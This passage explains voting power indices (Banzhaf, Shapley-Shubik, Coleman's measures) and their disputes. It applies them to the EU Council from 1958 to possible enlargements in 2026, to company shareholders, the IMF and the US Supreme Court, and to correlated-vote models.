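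Adding a powerless voter does not change a body's sensitivity. But sensitivity under majority rule grows with the square root of the number of voters, so a larger body usually has a higher figure. Felsenthal and Machover therefore use a relative index that is 0 for unanimity and 1 for simple majority. If H is the number of swings of all voters together and H_max is its value under simple majority, the index is

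log(H/n) / log(H_max/n)

This relative index can be compared only between rules with the same number of voters. For three voters under majority rule, it is 1. If two powerless voters join, it falls to 0.88, although nobody's influence has changed.

### Influence or a share of a prize

Whether nine voters should each be assigned a power of 1/9 under both majority and unanimity depends on what "power" means. In 1998, Felsenthal, Machover and William Zwicker distinguished I-power, a voter's influence over whether a proposal passes, from P-power, a voter's expected share of a fixed prize that the winning side divides among its members.

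Influence concerns decisions such as laws, which affect everyone, including those who voted against them. Each voter can judge a proposal on its merits, and the ballot can be secret. Dividing a prize requires bargaining and binding agreements, and the voting must be open so that the winners know who is entitled to a share. The voting rule does not determine how large the prize is. According to Machover, it therefore makes no sense to say that a voter has more P-power in absolute terms in one body than in another. If nine interchangeable voters compete for a prize, each should be assigned 1/9 under either rule.

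Felsenthal and Machover hold that measuring influence requires the absolute Banzhaf figure and that most real questions are about influence. Coleman had made a similar objection to the Shapley-Shubik index in 1971, arguing that a collective decision usually has consequences that the winners cannot divide among themselves. His exception was a party convention, where the delegations that back the successful candidate can share the spoils.

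#### The case for the Shapley-Shubik index

Napel defends the Shapley-Shubik index without assuming that voters compete for a prize. The coin-toss model treats proposals as fixed offers from outside, but members often negotiate over what a proposal contains. If the most enthusiastic supporters join first, the pivotal voter is the least enthusiastic one whose support is still needed, so that voter can demand concessions.

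In a more precise version, every voter has a favourite policy somewhere on a line, and these favourites are drawn independently from the same distribution. Under simple majority, no proposal can beat the favourite of the median voter, whose vote completes a majority when votes are counted from one end of the line. A voter's chance of being the median is the Shapley-Shubik index, and these chances add up to 1 because there is exactly one median voter. The index then measures influence over the content of a decision. Under this model, representatives' power in two-tier voting should be proportional to population, instead of its square root, if opinions within each constituency are similar enough.

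The Shapley-Shubik index is also a voter's chance of being decisive in a yes-or-no vote if all voters say yes with the same probability p and every value of p is equally likely. Birkmeier and Pukelsheim point out that sensitivity is then 1 under every rule, so each voter's chance of being decisive is also that voter's share. For nine voters, the chance is 1/9 under both majority and unanimity. Voters with a common p often nearly all agree, so each has a much better chance of being decisive under unanimity than if they voted by separate coin tosses. The seventyfold difference in the absolute Banzhaf index between the two rules depends on the assumption that voters decide independently.

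Machover replies that this model describes voters who behave like clones, which is information about the voters and not about the rule. When only the rule is known, Felsenthal and Machover treat all 2^n divisions as equally likely because there is no reason to favour any of them. One could also treat every possible number of yes votes as equally likely, which leads to the Shapley-Shubik index. Their choice is still an assumption about voters, but it is easier to defend because the divisions are the most basic cases, while a number of yes votes groups many divisions together.

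The Shapley-Shubik index is also disputed as a measure of prize shares. Felsenthal and Machover object that there is no convincing general theory of bargaining among more than two players. Napel notes that models in which a committee divides a fixed surplus support another measure, the nucleolus. The nucleolus is the division that minimizes the largest dissatisfaction of any coalition, then the second largest, and so on. The normalized Banzhaf index does not come from a theory of prizes.

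#### A test on company shareholders

*An Empirical Comparison of the Performance of Classical Power Indices* (Leech, 2002) compared the two indices with evidence about who controls companies. The data covered 444 large British companies in the mid-1980s, each a separate voting body. Case studies and stock market practice suggest that a shareholder with more than 30% of the shares almost always has effective control, and one with 20% to 30% often does. A good index should therefore be close to 1 for such shareholders, unless another large shareholder can oppose them.

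| Company | Largest holding | Second largest | Shapley-Shubik index of the largest | Normalized Banzhaf index of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun Life | 22.2% | 3.5% | 28% | 98% |
| Liberty | 22.6% | 22.6% | 25% | 20% |
| Securicor | 31.6% | 7.3% | 45% | 93% |
| Ropner | 41.0% | 6.0% | 68% | 100% |

Leech concluded that the Shapley-Shubik index seriously understates the power of dominant shareholders. The Banzhaf index also distinguishes clearly between Sun Life and Liberty, where a second shareholder is as large as the first. These results support the Banzhaf index as a measure of influence over company policy. They do not test the Shapley-Shubik index as a measure of prize shares, and Leech notes that the approach would not suit a vote on how to divide the profits.

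Leech compares the companies using the normalized index. This does little harm when one shareholder has almost complete control, because the absolute index is then also close to 1. For Liberty, however, the largest shareholder's normalized index is 20%, while its absolute index is about 50%, because it can decide the result when the remaining shares lean the opposite way from the second shareholder, which happens about half the time.

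### How easily a body can act

Under unanimity, each of nine voters has an absolute index of 1/256. The index is the same if a single yes vote is enough to pass a proposal, because a voter is then decisive only when the other eight all vote no. Coleman's examples of such a rule include a fire alarm, which any member of a group can set off. The absolute index therefore does not distinguish a body that can hardly ever act from one that almost always does.

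Coleman's power of a collectivity to act, A, fills this gap. It is the number of winning coalitions divided by 2^n, or the chance that a proposal passes if every voter tosses a coin. Leech (2002), in *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices to Inform the Choice of Voting Rule*, connects it to Coleman's other two figures, a member's power to prevent action, P, and to initiate action, I:

absolute index = 2 × P × A = 2 × I × (1 - A)

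| Yes votes needed out of nine | Power to act (A) | Absolute index | Power to prevent (P) | Power to initiate (I) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.998 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.500 | 0.273 | 0.273 | 0.273 |
| 6 | 0.254 | 0.219 | 0.431 | 0.147 |
| 9 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 1 | 0.002 |

When A is one half, as it is under simple majority with an odd number of voters, a member's absolute index, power to prevent and power to initiate are all equal. A higher quota increases the power to prevent and reduces the power to initiate. Voters who expect to disagree with the others may therefore prefer unanimity, even though it makes their absolute index tiny. Machover calls this the "Thatcher-in-Europe syndrome".

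Leech describes a dispute of this kind over the design of the IMF in the 1940s. The United States was to have 33% of the votes and wanted major decisions to require a four-fifths majority, which would give it a veto. John Maynard Keynes, who led the British delegation, objected that the rule would limit American power to change things as much as it increased American power to block them.

The United States kept its veto, so its P is 1. At the 85% quota, A is 1/87,000 by Kurz's count of winning coalitions. The formula therefore gives the United States an absolute index of 2/87,000, or about 0.002%.

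The power to act can be compared between bodies, and adding a powerless voter does not change it. Coleman found that the UN Security Council was almost unable to act under its original rules and that enlargement made this worse. The first Council had eleven members and needed seven yes votes, including those of all five permanent members. If one ignores abstentions, 57 of its 2,048 coalitions could win, or 2.8%. In the present Council of fifteen, 848 of 32,768 can win, or 2.6%.

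A voting body's power to act, A, can change with the number of voters even if the quota stays at the same percentage. Felsenthal and Machover calculate that with equal votes and a 75% quota, A is 5/16 for four voters and less than 1/25 for sixteen. For a hundred voters, it is below one in a million.

A voting body's ability to act can change greatly while its members' shares of power change little. *Voting Power in the Council of the European Union* (2026) finds that different quotas could raise the proportion of winning coalitions from 13.2% to 20.8% without changing any member's Shapley-Shubik index by as much as 3.5%.

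### Which figure to use

The right figure depends on the question. The raw count is mainly a step in calculating the others.

| Question | Figure |
|---|---|
| How does one member's influence compare with another's in the same body? | Normalized index, or the ratio of swings |
| Did a member gain or lose influence when the body or its rule changed? | Absolute index |
| In which of two bodies does a member have more influence? | Absolute index |
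| Which rule gives a fixed number of voters the most influence altogether? | Sensitivity |
| How easily can the body pass proposals? | Coleman's power to act |
| How well can a member block proposals, or get them passed? | Coleman's power to prevent, or to initiate |
| What share of a fixed prize can a member expect? | Shapley-Shubik index or nucleolus, depending on the bargaining model |

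## The EU Council as it grew from six members

France's raw swing count rose more than fivefold between 1958, when the Council of the European Economic Community had six members, and 1973, when it had nine. Over the same period, its chance of deciding a vote fell by a third. The table uses the swing counts already worked out for each type of voter.

| | France 1958 | France 1973 | Belgium 1958 | Belgium 1973 | Luxembourg 1958 | Luxembourg 1973 |
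|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | 4 of 17 | 10 of 58 | 2 of 17 | 5 of 58 | 1 of 17 | 2 of 58 |
| Share of votes | 23.5% | 17.2% | 11.8% | 8.6% | 5.9% | 3.4% |
| Total Banzhaf power | 10 | 53 | 6 | 29 | 0 | 5 |
| Absolute index | 0.3125 | 0.207 | 0.1875 | 0.113 | 0 | 0.020 |
| Normalized index | 23.8% | 16.7% | 14.3% | 9.1% | 0 | 1.6% |

Raw swing counts are useful only for comparing members at the same date. France had 1.67 times as many swings as Belgium in 1958 and 1.83 times as many in 1973, although it had twice Belgium's votes both times. The rise in France's count from 10 to 53 does not show whether its influence changed, because the number of possible sets of other voters also rose, from 32 to 256.

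The absolute index, a country's chance of being decisive, shows whether that country lost influence. It fell by 34% for France and 40% for Belgium. The normalized index shows each country's share of the members' total influence at each date. It fell by less, 30% for France and 36% for Belgium, because the total also shrank.

The Council's sensitivity, the sum of its members' Banzhaf powers, fell from 1.31 in 1958 to 1.24 in 1973. Simple majority voting with one vote per member gives the highest sensitivity possible for a body of a given size, which was 1.88 for the six members in 1958 and 2.46 for the nine in 1973. The Council therefore had 70% of the possible sensitivity in 1958 and 50% in 1973.

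### How Luxembourg gained power

When a body admits more voters, an existing voter can gain power even though its share of the votes falls, as Luxembourg did in 1973. Kovács, Petróczy and Pásztor (2025), in *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans*, trace this idea to Steven Brams and Paul Affuso, who called it the paradox of new members in 1976.

The weights also changed in 1973, but the new weights alone would not have changed any state's voting power. If the six founders had used their 1973 weights (10, 10, 10, 5, 5 and 2) among themselves, with a quota of 30 out of 42, the same coalitions would have won as in 1958. The three large states together would have had 30 votes, as would any two of them with Belgium and the Netherlands. No losing coalition would have had more than 27, and Luxembourg would still have been powerless.

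The members that joined in 1973 brought 16 votes, and the quota rose to 41. Luxembourg, with two votes, had five swings, and in each the other yes votes totalled 40, one short of the quota. Before 1973, no group of the other members could be exactly one vote short.

Felsenthal and Machover attribute Luxembourg's gains mostly to blunders in allocating weights. Its earlier lack of power did little harm, since the Treaty of Rome postponed majority voting until 1966 and the Council rarely used it before 1973. The paradox is also less strange for a voter that starts with no power, because any change in its power must be a gain.

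Luxembourg's voting power rose and fell again with later enlargements. The next table gives the absolute indices of Luxembourg and Denmark and the Council's power to act, which is its chance of passing a proposal. The power to act follows from Felsenthal and Machover's figures for resistance to change.

| Year | Members | Quota | Chance of passing | Sensitivity | Luxembourg | Denmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
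| 1958 | 6 | 12 of 17 | 21.9% | 1.31 | 0 | not a member |
| 1973 | 9 | 41 of 58 | 14.6% | 1.24 | 0.020 | 0.082 |
| 1981 | 10 | 45 of 63 | 13.7% | 1.24 | 0.051 | 0.051 |
| 1986 | 12 | 54 of 76 | 9.8% | 1.09 | 0.020 | 0.050 |
| 1995 | 15 | 62 of 87 | 7.8% | 1.01 | 0.023 | 0.036 |

From 1973 on, Denmark had three votes and Luxembourg two. When Greece joined with five votes in 1981, the two countries became interchangeable. Replacing Luxembourg's yes with Denmark's could change the result only if the other yes votes came to exactly 42, three short of the quota. The other members had 10, 5 or 3 votes, and only Ireland had 3, so their totals always ended in 0, 3, 5 or 8. When Spain joined with eight votes in 1986, a total of 51 became possible, three short of the new quota. Denmark then had two and a half times Luxembourg's power.

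The quota stayed at about 71% of the votes throughout, but the chance of passing a proposal fell at every enlargement. Felsenthal and Machover think the governments probably meant to keep things as they were. They warned in 2000 that keeping the same percentage in a Council of 28 could lead to paralysis.

Ireland's case shows how the normalized index can mislead. When Spain and Portugal joined in 1986, Ireland's normalized index rose from 4.1% to 4.6%, but its absolute index fell slightly, from 0.051 to 0.050. All ten existing members lost power, but Ireland and Denmark lost much less than the others, so Ireland's share of the total rose.

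### The present rule

The Council has not used negotiated voting weights since the Lisbon Treaty's voting reform took effect in 2014. A proposal now needs the support of at least 55% of the member states, currently 15 of 27, and those states must have at least 65% of the EU's population. However, blocking a proposal on population grounds requires at least four opposing states, so any 24 states can pass a proposal whatever their population.

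On the 2023 population figures that Kovács and colleagues use, the exception changes the result for only 24 of the 134 million possible coalitions. For example, Germany, France and Ireland have 35.15% of the population, so without the exception they could block a proposal that the other 24 members support. Kovács and colleagues, who cite an earlier count of 19 such coalitions, reasonably leave the exception out of their calculations.

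A member can have a swing in two ways. In the first, exactly 14 other states vote yes, and adding the member makes 15 states with at least 65% of the population. In the second, at least 15 other states vote yes, but they fall short of 65% of the population by no more than the member's own share. The chance of the first kind of swing is almost the same for all small members. The chance of the second kind grows with population, much as power grows with votes in a large weighted body.

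In the study's figures, a member's normalized index rises almost linearly with its population. The index is about 1.68% plus 0.54 percentage points for each 1% of the EU's population living in that state. This formula is within 0.04 points of the published figure for each of the 22 smaller members, and within 0.4 points for the five largest. Roughly 45% of the total is therefore split equally among the states, and the rest is split roughly in proportion to population.

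| Member | Normalized Banzhaf index | Share of population | Shapley-Shubik index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 12.21% | 18.81% | 18.14% |
| France | 10.08% | 15.18% | 13.60% |
| Poland | 6.21% | 8.20% | 6.64% |
| Sweden | 2.93% | 2.35% | 2.43% |
| Portugal | 2.93% | 2.33% | 2.42% |
| Luxembourg | 1.75% | 0.15% | 0.85% |
| Malta | 1.74% | 0.12% | 0.83% |

Germany has about 157 times Malta's population and seven times its power. Luxembourg has about a quarter more people than Malta but less than 1% more power. The two countries count equally towards the required 15 states, so it matters which of them votes yes only if at least 14 other members do too and those members would reach 65% of the EU's population with Luxembourg but not with Malta. Their combined share must therefore fall in a range about 0.03 percentage points wide. By a rough estimate, this happens for a few in every 10,000 sets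 of the other members.

Sweden and Portugal have the same published index, but they are probably not interchangeable. The other 25 members can form 33.5 million sets, and some of these would almost certainly reach the population threshold with the larger of the two countries but not with the smaller. A larger member is always at least as useful to a coalition as a smaller one, so the rule is a complete game, and exact swing counts would show whether the two are interchangeable.

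### Blocs under the double majority

That ranking by population can break down once members form blocs. Kovács and colleagues calculate the power of several blocs, including the Visegrád Group of Poland, Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic. As a bloc, the group has more power than Germany on the normalized Banzhaf index but less on the Shapley-Shubik index. A bloc of Denmark, Sweden, Finland and the three Baltic states ranks first on the Banzhaf index and fourth on the Shapley-Shubik index.

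Kovács and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the double quota. The Visegrád Group brings four states with 14% of the population, while Germany brings one state with 19%, so neither is always the more useful partner. If the eleven largest of the other 22 members support a proposal, it passes with the Visegrád Group, for a total of fifteen states, but fails with Germany, for a total of twelve. If all 22 except France, Belgium and Ireland support it, it passes with Germany but fails with the Visegrád Group because its supporters have only 62% of the population.

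In the study, France and Germany have normalized Banzhaf indices of 12.21% and 10.08% separately, or 22.29% together, but 18.35% as a bloc. Their combined absolute index stays the same, because a bloc of two always has an absolute index equal to the sum of its members' indices. Their normalized share falls because the sum of all members' absolute indices rises by about a fifth when they merge.

### Enlargement to 33 or 36 members

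The 2025 study considers two enlargements. In the first, Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Kosovo, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Serbia join, making 33 members. In the second, Georgia, Moldova and Ukraine also join, making 36. The study leaves out Turkey because its negotiations have been stalled since 2018. The population data come from Eurostat and the OECD and put Ukraine's population at nearly 41 million, a figure the war has made uncertain. A program computes both indices from a compressed diagram of the winning coalitions.

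| | 27 members | 33 members | 36 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| States needed | 15 (55.6%) | 19 (57.6%) | 20 (55.6%) |
| Population compared with now | same | +3.9% | +14.5% |
| Normalized index of a Franco-German bloc | 18.35% | 13.98% | 14.59% |
| Normalized index of a bloc of the six founders | 37.99% | 24.76% | 25.84% |
| Normalized index of Serbia | not a member | 2.36% | 2.04% |
| Normalized index of Montenegro | not a member | 1.80% | 1.41% |

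With 33 members, the largest countries lose the most, and the smallest current members have a larger share of power than they do today. Kovács and colleagues call this the paradox of new members. Six small countries add little population but raise the number of states needed by four, so the equal-vote part of the rule counts for more. Rounding adds to the effect, because 55% of 33 is 18.15, which rounds up to 19. With 36 members, the threshold is only one state higher, the population is much larger, and every current member has a smaller share.

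In a Union of 36, Ukraine would rank fifth in voting power, with 5.40% against Poland's 4.91%. Germany's share would fall from 12.21% to 10.08%. Even so, the blocs that include both France and Germany score slightly higher on the Banzhaf index with 36 members than with 33, because population counts for more relative to the number of states.

The study reports only the normalized Banzhaf index, so its gains and losses are changes in shares. It wrongly describes this index as the probability that a country influences a decision. Felsenthal and Machover's tables for two proposed rules in a 28-member Council show that a country's share can fall while its absolute index rises. One rule required 14 states with 60% of the population, and the other required 15 states with just over half of it. Under the second rule, Spain's share was lower (4.7% instead of 6.2%), but its absolute index was higher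 (0.162 instead of 0.146).

Malta is so small that almost all of its swings occur when exactly 14 of the other 26 members vote yes, or exactly 18 of the other 32 after the first enlargement. If each vote is a coin toss, the enlargement would lower the chance of exactly that many yes votes from 14.4% to 11.0%. It would also raise the chance that those states have at least 65% of the population from about 20% to about 26%, if the smaller members' combined population is treated as following a bell curve. Multiplying the two chances gives a rough swing probability of 2.9% now and 2.8% after the enlargement. Malta's own influence would therefore barely change, and its larger share would come mainly from other countries' losses.

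By the same estimate, the present Council's sensitivity is about 1.7 and Germany's absolute index is about 0.2. The program has already counted the swings, so exact figures would only require changing the divisor.

### The Union at the end of 2026

By early December 2026, none of the nine countries had joined, and they were no longer progressing together as the study assumes. *EU candidates accelerate, but stark contrasts persist in accession progress* (2026), in The Brussels Times, summarizes the European Commission's assessment of 4 November. Montenegro could finish its negotiations by the end of the year if the member states agreed, and work on its accession treaty had begun. Albania had opened all its groups of negotiating chapters, the policy areas in which a candidate must meet EU conditions. Moldova and Ukraine had each opened four groups and met the conditions for opening the rest.

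Serbia had made no substantive progress. The Commission said that Bosnia and Herzegovina was increasingly disengaging from the process and that Kosovo's reforms had stalled. North Macedonia had not yet adopted the constitutional changes it had promised. The Commission called Georgia a candidate "in name only". On 19 November, Montenegro closed two more chapters, leaving ten of its 33 still to close, according to The New Union Post's *Montenegro inches forward in nail-biting EU negotiations* (2026).

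The next Council may therefore have 28 members, a size between the present one and those in the study's scenarios. The threshold would rise to 16 states, or 57.1%, while the population would grow by only about 0.1%. Kovács and colleagues cite 2022 work in which Werner Kirsch found that a threshold of 16 would shift power from large countries to small ones. If a member left instead, small countries would also benefit, because 55% of 26 still rounds up to 15.

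If Albania, Moldova and Ukraine followed Montenegro into the EU, the Council would have 31 members and a decision would need the support of 18 states, or 58.1%, a higher proportion than in either of the study's scenarios. The EU's population would grow by about a tenth, with nearly all of the increase coming from Ukraine. Rounding up to 18 states would favour the small countries, but Ukraine's size would work against them, so only a new calculation could show who would gain.

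## When voters are alike under the rule but vote differently

Every Banzhaf figure for the EU Council is calculated by assuming that governments vote independently of one another and that each is equally likely to vote yes or no. Real governments have allies and opponents, so neither assumption is literally true.

Whether two voters are interchangeable depends only on which coalitions win, not on these assumptions. Their chances of deciding a vote also depend on how everyone else votes, so they can differ if the others side with one far more often than with the other.

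### Three voters, two of whom usually agree

Suppose A, B and C decide by simple majority, and each votes yes half the time. A and B agree on 90% of proposals, while C's votes are unrelated to theirs. C is decisive only when A and B disagree, which happens on 10% of proposals. A is decisive when B and C disagree, which happens half the time, and the same holds for B. The absolute Banzhaf index is 0.5 for all three because it is calculated as if A and B also disagreed half the time.

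The rule treats A, B and C alike. If B began to agree with C instead of A, A would be the outsider, with a 0.1 chance of being decisive. A and B have equal power because exchanging them changes neither the winning coalitions nor the pattern of votes. Exchanging C with either of them also leaves the winning coalitions the same, but it changes the pattern of votes.

In this example, A and C also differ in how often they are on the prevailing side, though the two rates would be equal under the coin-toss assumption. A loses only when B and C both vote the other way, which happens 5% of the time, so A prevails 95% of the time. C prevails 55% of the time.

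| | A and B | C |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute Banzhaf index | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Actual chance of being decisive | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Chance of prevailing (r) | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Penrose's 2r - 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Penrose's formula still gives C's chance of being decisive, but for A it gives 0.9 when the actual chance is 0.5. The formula works only if a voter who is not decisive prevails half the time. A prevails 90% of the time in those cases because B usually votes the same way.

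Gelman (2003), in *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma*, defines a voter's power as the chance that a proposal passes if the voter votes yes, minus the chance that it passes if the voter votes no. For A this is 0.95 - 0.05 = 0.9. That figure makes sense if B takes cues from A, because B would usually switch when A did. If A and B only think alike, changing A's vote would not change B's, and 0.5 is the better figure. A voting record with 90% agreement is consistent with both cases.

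### Success and decisiveness

Laruelle and Valenciano (2005), in *A critical reappraisal of some voting power paradoxes*, describe a voting situation by its rule and a probability for every possible set of yes voters. From these they calculate a voter's success, which is the chance that the result matches the voter's vote, and decisiveness, which is the chance that the result matches the vote and the vote is critical to it. The absolute Banzhaf index and the Shapley-Shubik index are both special cases of decisiveness.

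In both cases, the probability of a set depends only on how many voters it contains. Laruelle and Valenciano prove that under any such probabilities, a voter with a more desirable seat has at least as much success and decisiveness as one with a less desirable seat, so interchangeable voters tie on both measures. They still tie when votes are correlated, provided that everyone's votes are correlated in the same way.

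If the correlations between votes are uneven, a voter with a higher Banzhaf index may prevail and be decisive less often than one with a lower index. In one of their examples, a large right-wing party can pass a proposal with any one of three small left-wing parties, while the small parties can pass one without the large party only if all three agree. The absolute Banzhaf indices are 3/4 for the large party and 1/4 for each small one. Suppose the left-wing parties always vote together and against the large party. The large party then never prevails and is never decisive, while each small party always prevails and is always decisive.

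A voter's decisiveness can also fall when another voter starts to follow it. Laruelle and Valenciano give an example with three voters under majority rule. Voters 1 and 3 say yes and voter 2 says no with probability 9/16, and each of the other seven divisions has probability 1/16. Voter 1 is decisive with probability 3/4. If voter 2 starts to copy voter 1, voter 1's decisiveness falls to 1/4, because voters 2 and 3 now usually agree and form a majority without voter 1. Voter 1's success rises from 7/8 to 1. Voter 1 has in effect gained a second vote, so the fall in decisiveness does not reflect a loss of influence. Laruelle and Valenciano argue that the literature has paid too little attention to success.

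Success also has a weakness, because a voter can prevail often without having any influence. Machover's *Discussion topic* (2007) gives the example of a powerless voter who happens to share a dictator's opinions, and so prevails as often as the dictator. Gelman's difference has the same problem.

The note also gives an example against using decisiveness to measure influence. Five voters decide by majority, but they never split three to two, and the other twelve divisions are equally likely. Nobody is ever decisive, yet it would be absurd to call all five powerless. Machover concludes that a voter's chance of being decisive is a sound measure of influence as long as that voter votes independently of the others. That chance then equals the rate at which a proposal's chance of passing rises as the voter becomes more likely to vote yes. In the example with A, B and C, only C votes independently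 of the others.

Others disagree about what the five-voter example proves. In *Voting power as a probability when votes are not independent*, Kaniovski keeps the definition of voting power as the probability of casting a decisive vote and treats influence by other means as separate. In *Measuring Influence under Probability Models with Dependent Votes*, Beisbart (2007) extends the usual measure to a series of powers of different ranks, which together describe a voter's influence.

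### Voters with political positions

An earlier model, in Shenoy's *The Banzhaf Power Index for Political Games* (1982), suggests where such correlations might come from. It gives each voter a position in a space of political opinions. In the simplest version, the space is a line from -1/2 on the far left to 1/2 on the far right, and each proposal is equally likely to be leftward or rightward. A voter at position x supports a rightward proposal with probability 1/2 + x and a leftward one with probability 1/2 - x. Given the proposal, voters decide independently, but those on the same side of the centre tend to support the same proposals.

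For three voters under majority rule, A's index is the chance that B and C disagree. Averaged over the two kinds of proposal, this is

A's index = 1/2 - 2 × x_B × x_C

A's own position does not appear in the formula. If all three voters are at the centre, each has the ordinary power of 1/2. The earlier example corresponds to A and B at 0.447 and C at the centre, which gives A and B power 0.5 each and C power 0.1.

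| Positions of A, B and C | Majority rule | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| All at the centre | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 |
| A at the centre, B and C far right | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 |
| A far left, B and C far right | 0, 1, 1 | 1/2, 0, 0 |
| A far left, B at the centre, C far right | 1/2, 1, 1/2 | 1/4, 0, 1/4 |

All three voters are interchangeable under both rules, so the differences come entirely from their opinions. Voters who share a position always have the same index. Shenoy concludes that a voter gains power by being moderate relative to the others under majority rule and extreme under unanimity. In the last row, A and C never agree, so B always decides the vote under majority rule and can never decide it under unanimity.

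The results depend on how many political dimensions the model includes. If the space has two dimensions and proposals can point in any direction, the indices under majority rule in the third row become 1/4, 3/4 and 3/4, because B and C split on some proposals that have little to do with left and right. Shenoy considers the ordinary index suitable for designing rules and judging their fairness, but often invalid for describing how members will act.

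### Nine justices with equal votes

The nine justices of the US Supreme Court are interchangeable under its simple majority rule, and each has an absolute index of 0.273. Kaniovski and Leech (2007), in *A Behavioural Power Index*, compared this figure with the voting records of three benches, each a fixed group of nine justices. To measure a justice's power, they kept that justice's chance of a yes vote at one half and took the behaviour of the other eight from the records. They kept the chance at one half because they regard power as a capacity that exists whether or not its holder uses it.

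| Chief Justice | Cases | Share of the 512 possible divisions that occurred | Average correlation between two justices' votes | Equivalent number of independent voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warren | 416 | 9.4% | 0.67 | 1.48 |
| Burger | 1,110 | 31.6% | 0.39 | 2.21 |
| Rehnquist | 683 | 21.5% | 0.50 | 1.79 |

The last column uses a measure by Coleman. On the Warren bench, the share of yes votes varied from case to case about as much as it would among one and a half independent voters. The justices had unequal power on all three benches, and none had more than 0.273. Black, Douglas and Clark on the Warren bench fell furthest below that figure. Positive correlation between votes tends to lower every justice's chance of being decisive because it makes four-to-four splits among the other eight rarer.

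The coin-toss assumption has two parts, that votes are independent and that yes and no are equally likely. Suppose three voters decide by majority rule. If yes and no are equally likely but every pair of votes has correlation c, each voter is decisive with probability (1 - c)/2. If the votes are independent but each is yes with probability p, that probability is 2p(1 - p). A correlation of 0.5 therefore lowers it from 0.5 to 0.25, while a yes probability of 0.6 lowers it only to 0.48. Kaniovski derived the general result for majority rule with equal votes, in which the error from assuming coin tosses is linear in the correlation and polynomial in the distance of p from one half.

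### Do larger electorates have closer elections?

The coin-toss assumption matters most in practice for Penrose's square-root law, under which a citizen's power is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of voters. *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, 2004) tested the law against election results.

In an electorate of n voters, a voter is decisive if the others tie. The chance of this is roughly the height of the probability curve for the vote share at 50%, divided by n. If everyone tosses a coin, the vote share varies less in larger electorates, so the height grows in proportion to √n and the chance is proportional to 1/√n. If the curve has the same shape in electorates of every size, the chance is proportional to 1/n. The square-root law therefore holds only if elections are much closer, in percentage terms, in large places than in small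 ones.

Gelman and colleagues fitted curves in which the winning margin, as a share of the vote, is proportional to n^a, where n is the number of voters. Coin tossing implies a = -0.5, and a = 0 means that size makes no difference. For presidential votes in the US states from 1960 to 2000, the best fit was a = -0.16. Elections for state legislatures, the US House and Senate and European national parliaments also gave values closer to 0 than to -0.5. Across all the data, a was about -0.1, so a vote's chance of being decisive is roughly proportional to n^-0.9.

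Gelman and colleagues attribute this to local, regional and national swings. California had 38 times as many voters as Vermont in 2000. If it behaved like 38 independent Vermonts, its vote share would vary only about a sixth as much as Vermont's, but it varies more than that. To test their explanation, they removed the swings from the presidential data by shifting the results so that each national vote was a tie, then assigning congressional districts to states at random. The exponent became -0.494, almost exactly the -0.5 of the square-root law.

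These results change what counts as a fair allocation of votes. Penrose wrote that a nation of 400 million should have ten times as many votes in a world assembly as a nation of 4 million. If votes are proportional to population raised to the power 0.9 instead of 0.5, the ratio is 63. Gelman and colleagues hesitate to recommend an exponent of 0.9, which lacks the appeal of a simple rule, and conclude that votes in proportion to population are basically fair. They also reject Banzhaf's finding that the Electoral College favours citizens of large states. They used election forecasts to estimate a voter's chance of casting a decisive vote, and found that it hardly varied with the size of the state and was slightly higher in the very smallest.

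### The case for looking only at the rule

In a reply to earlier critics, Felsenthal and Machover call a voting rule an "empty shell" that should be judged without regard to who the voters are. They argue that a constitution designed around today's alliances would soon be out of date, because governments and their alliances change and countries can agree on one issue and clash on another. Britain and Spain, for example, could be at opposite extremes on fishing and close together on something else. Felsenthal and Machover compare equal power under a rule with equality before the law, which is also formal and does not promise equal results. They use the index mainly to design and assess rules. It also serves as a benchmark for measuring the effect of real preferences and, when nothing is known about future votes, as a long-run estimate of actual power.

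Gelman and colleagues accept that a constitution should ignore passing political patterns. They note that nobody proposes giving Utah and Massachusetts extra electoral votes because those states are far from the national median. But they argue that a model can treat all voters equally, without knowing who they are, and still use what is known about how electorates generally behave instead of assuming that all combinations of votes are equally likely. Other models that treat every voter alike allow votes to be correlated, and in these the chance of being decisive can be proportional to 1/√n, 1/n or anything in between.

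Felsenthal and Machover's defence is strongest for comparisons between interchangeable voters. Denmark and Luxembourg had equal power in the Council of 1981 under any model that treats the two countries alike, so a record of how they voted would not show whether the rule was fair between them. Voters who are not interchangeable can also have equal power, but that equality may hold only when yes and no are equally likely.

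The sizes of the figures are harder to defend. Both the index of 0.273 for a justice and the square-root law assume that votes are independent. Unlike passing alliances, the swings that Gelman and colleagues found persist in House data from 1896 to 1992, and it would be strange to design a lasting constitution on the assumption that they will stop. The evidence favours Gelman and colleagues on how to allocate votes between constituencies, but it concerns popular elections and does not show how governments vote in a council.

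Kaniovski and Das (2015), in *Measuring voting power in games with correlated votes using Bahadur's parametrisation*, used simulations to study all voting games with up to six players. They found that both the absolute Banzhaf index and the Shapley-Shubik index tend to overestimate power when votes are correlated. The Shapley-Shubik index is usually closer to the true chance of being decisive, including in the EU Council. They therefore prefer it for analysing existing bodies and consider the Banzhaf index better suited to designing new ones.

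The laboratory study *Standard Voting Power Indices Work* was more favourable to the standard indices. Its subjects controlled blocks of votes and bargained in supervised online chat rooms, and two standard indices reflected their power better than other indices or their vote shares did. But the experimenters chose subjects and procedures to reduce every political force except vote trading, and this removes most of the differences between people that the critics have in mind.

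Recent applications still mostly start from the voting rule. In its 2025 calculations for the EU Council, *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans* uses the Banzhaf index to measure power before anything is known about the voters. *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (2025) adds groups of members who have agreed in advance to act together, and applies the resulting index to the IMF as of March 2025. These groups add some information about the voters, but they can't represent partial correlation, such as two members who agree 90% of the time.
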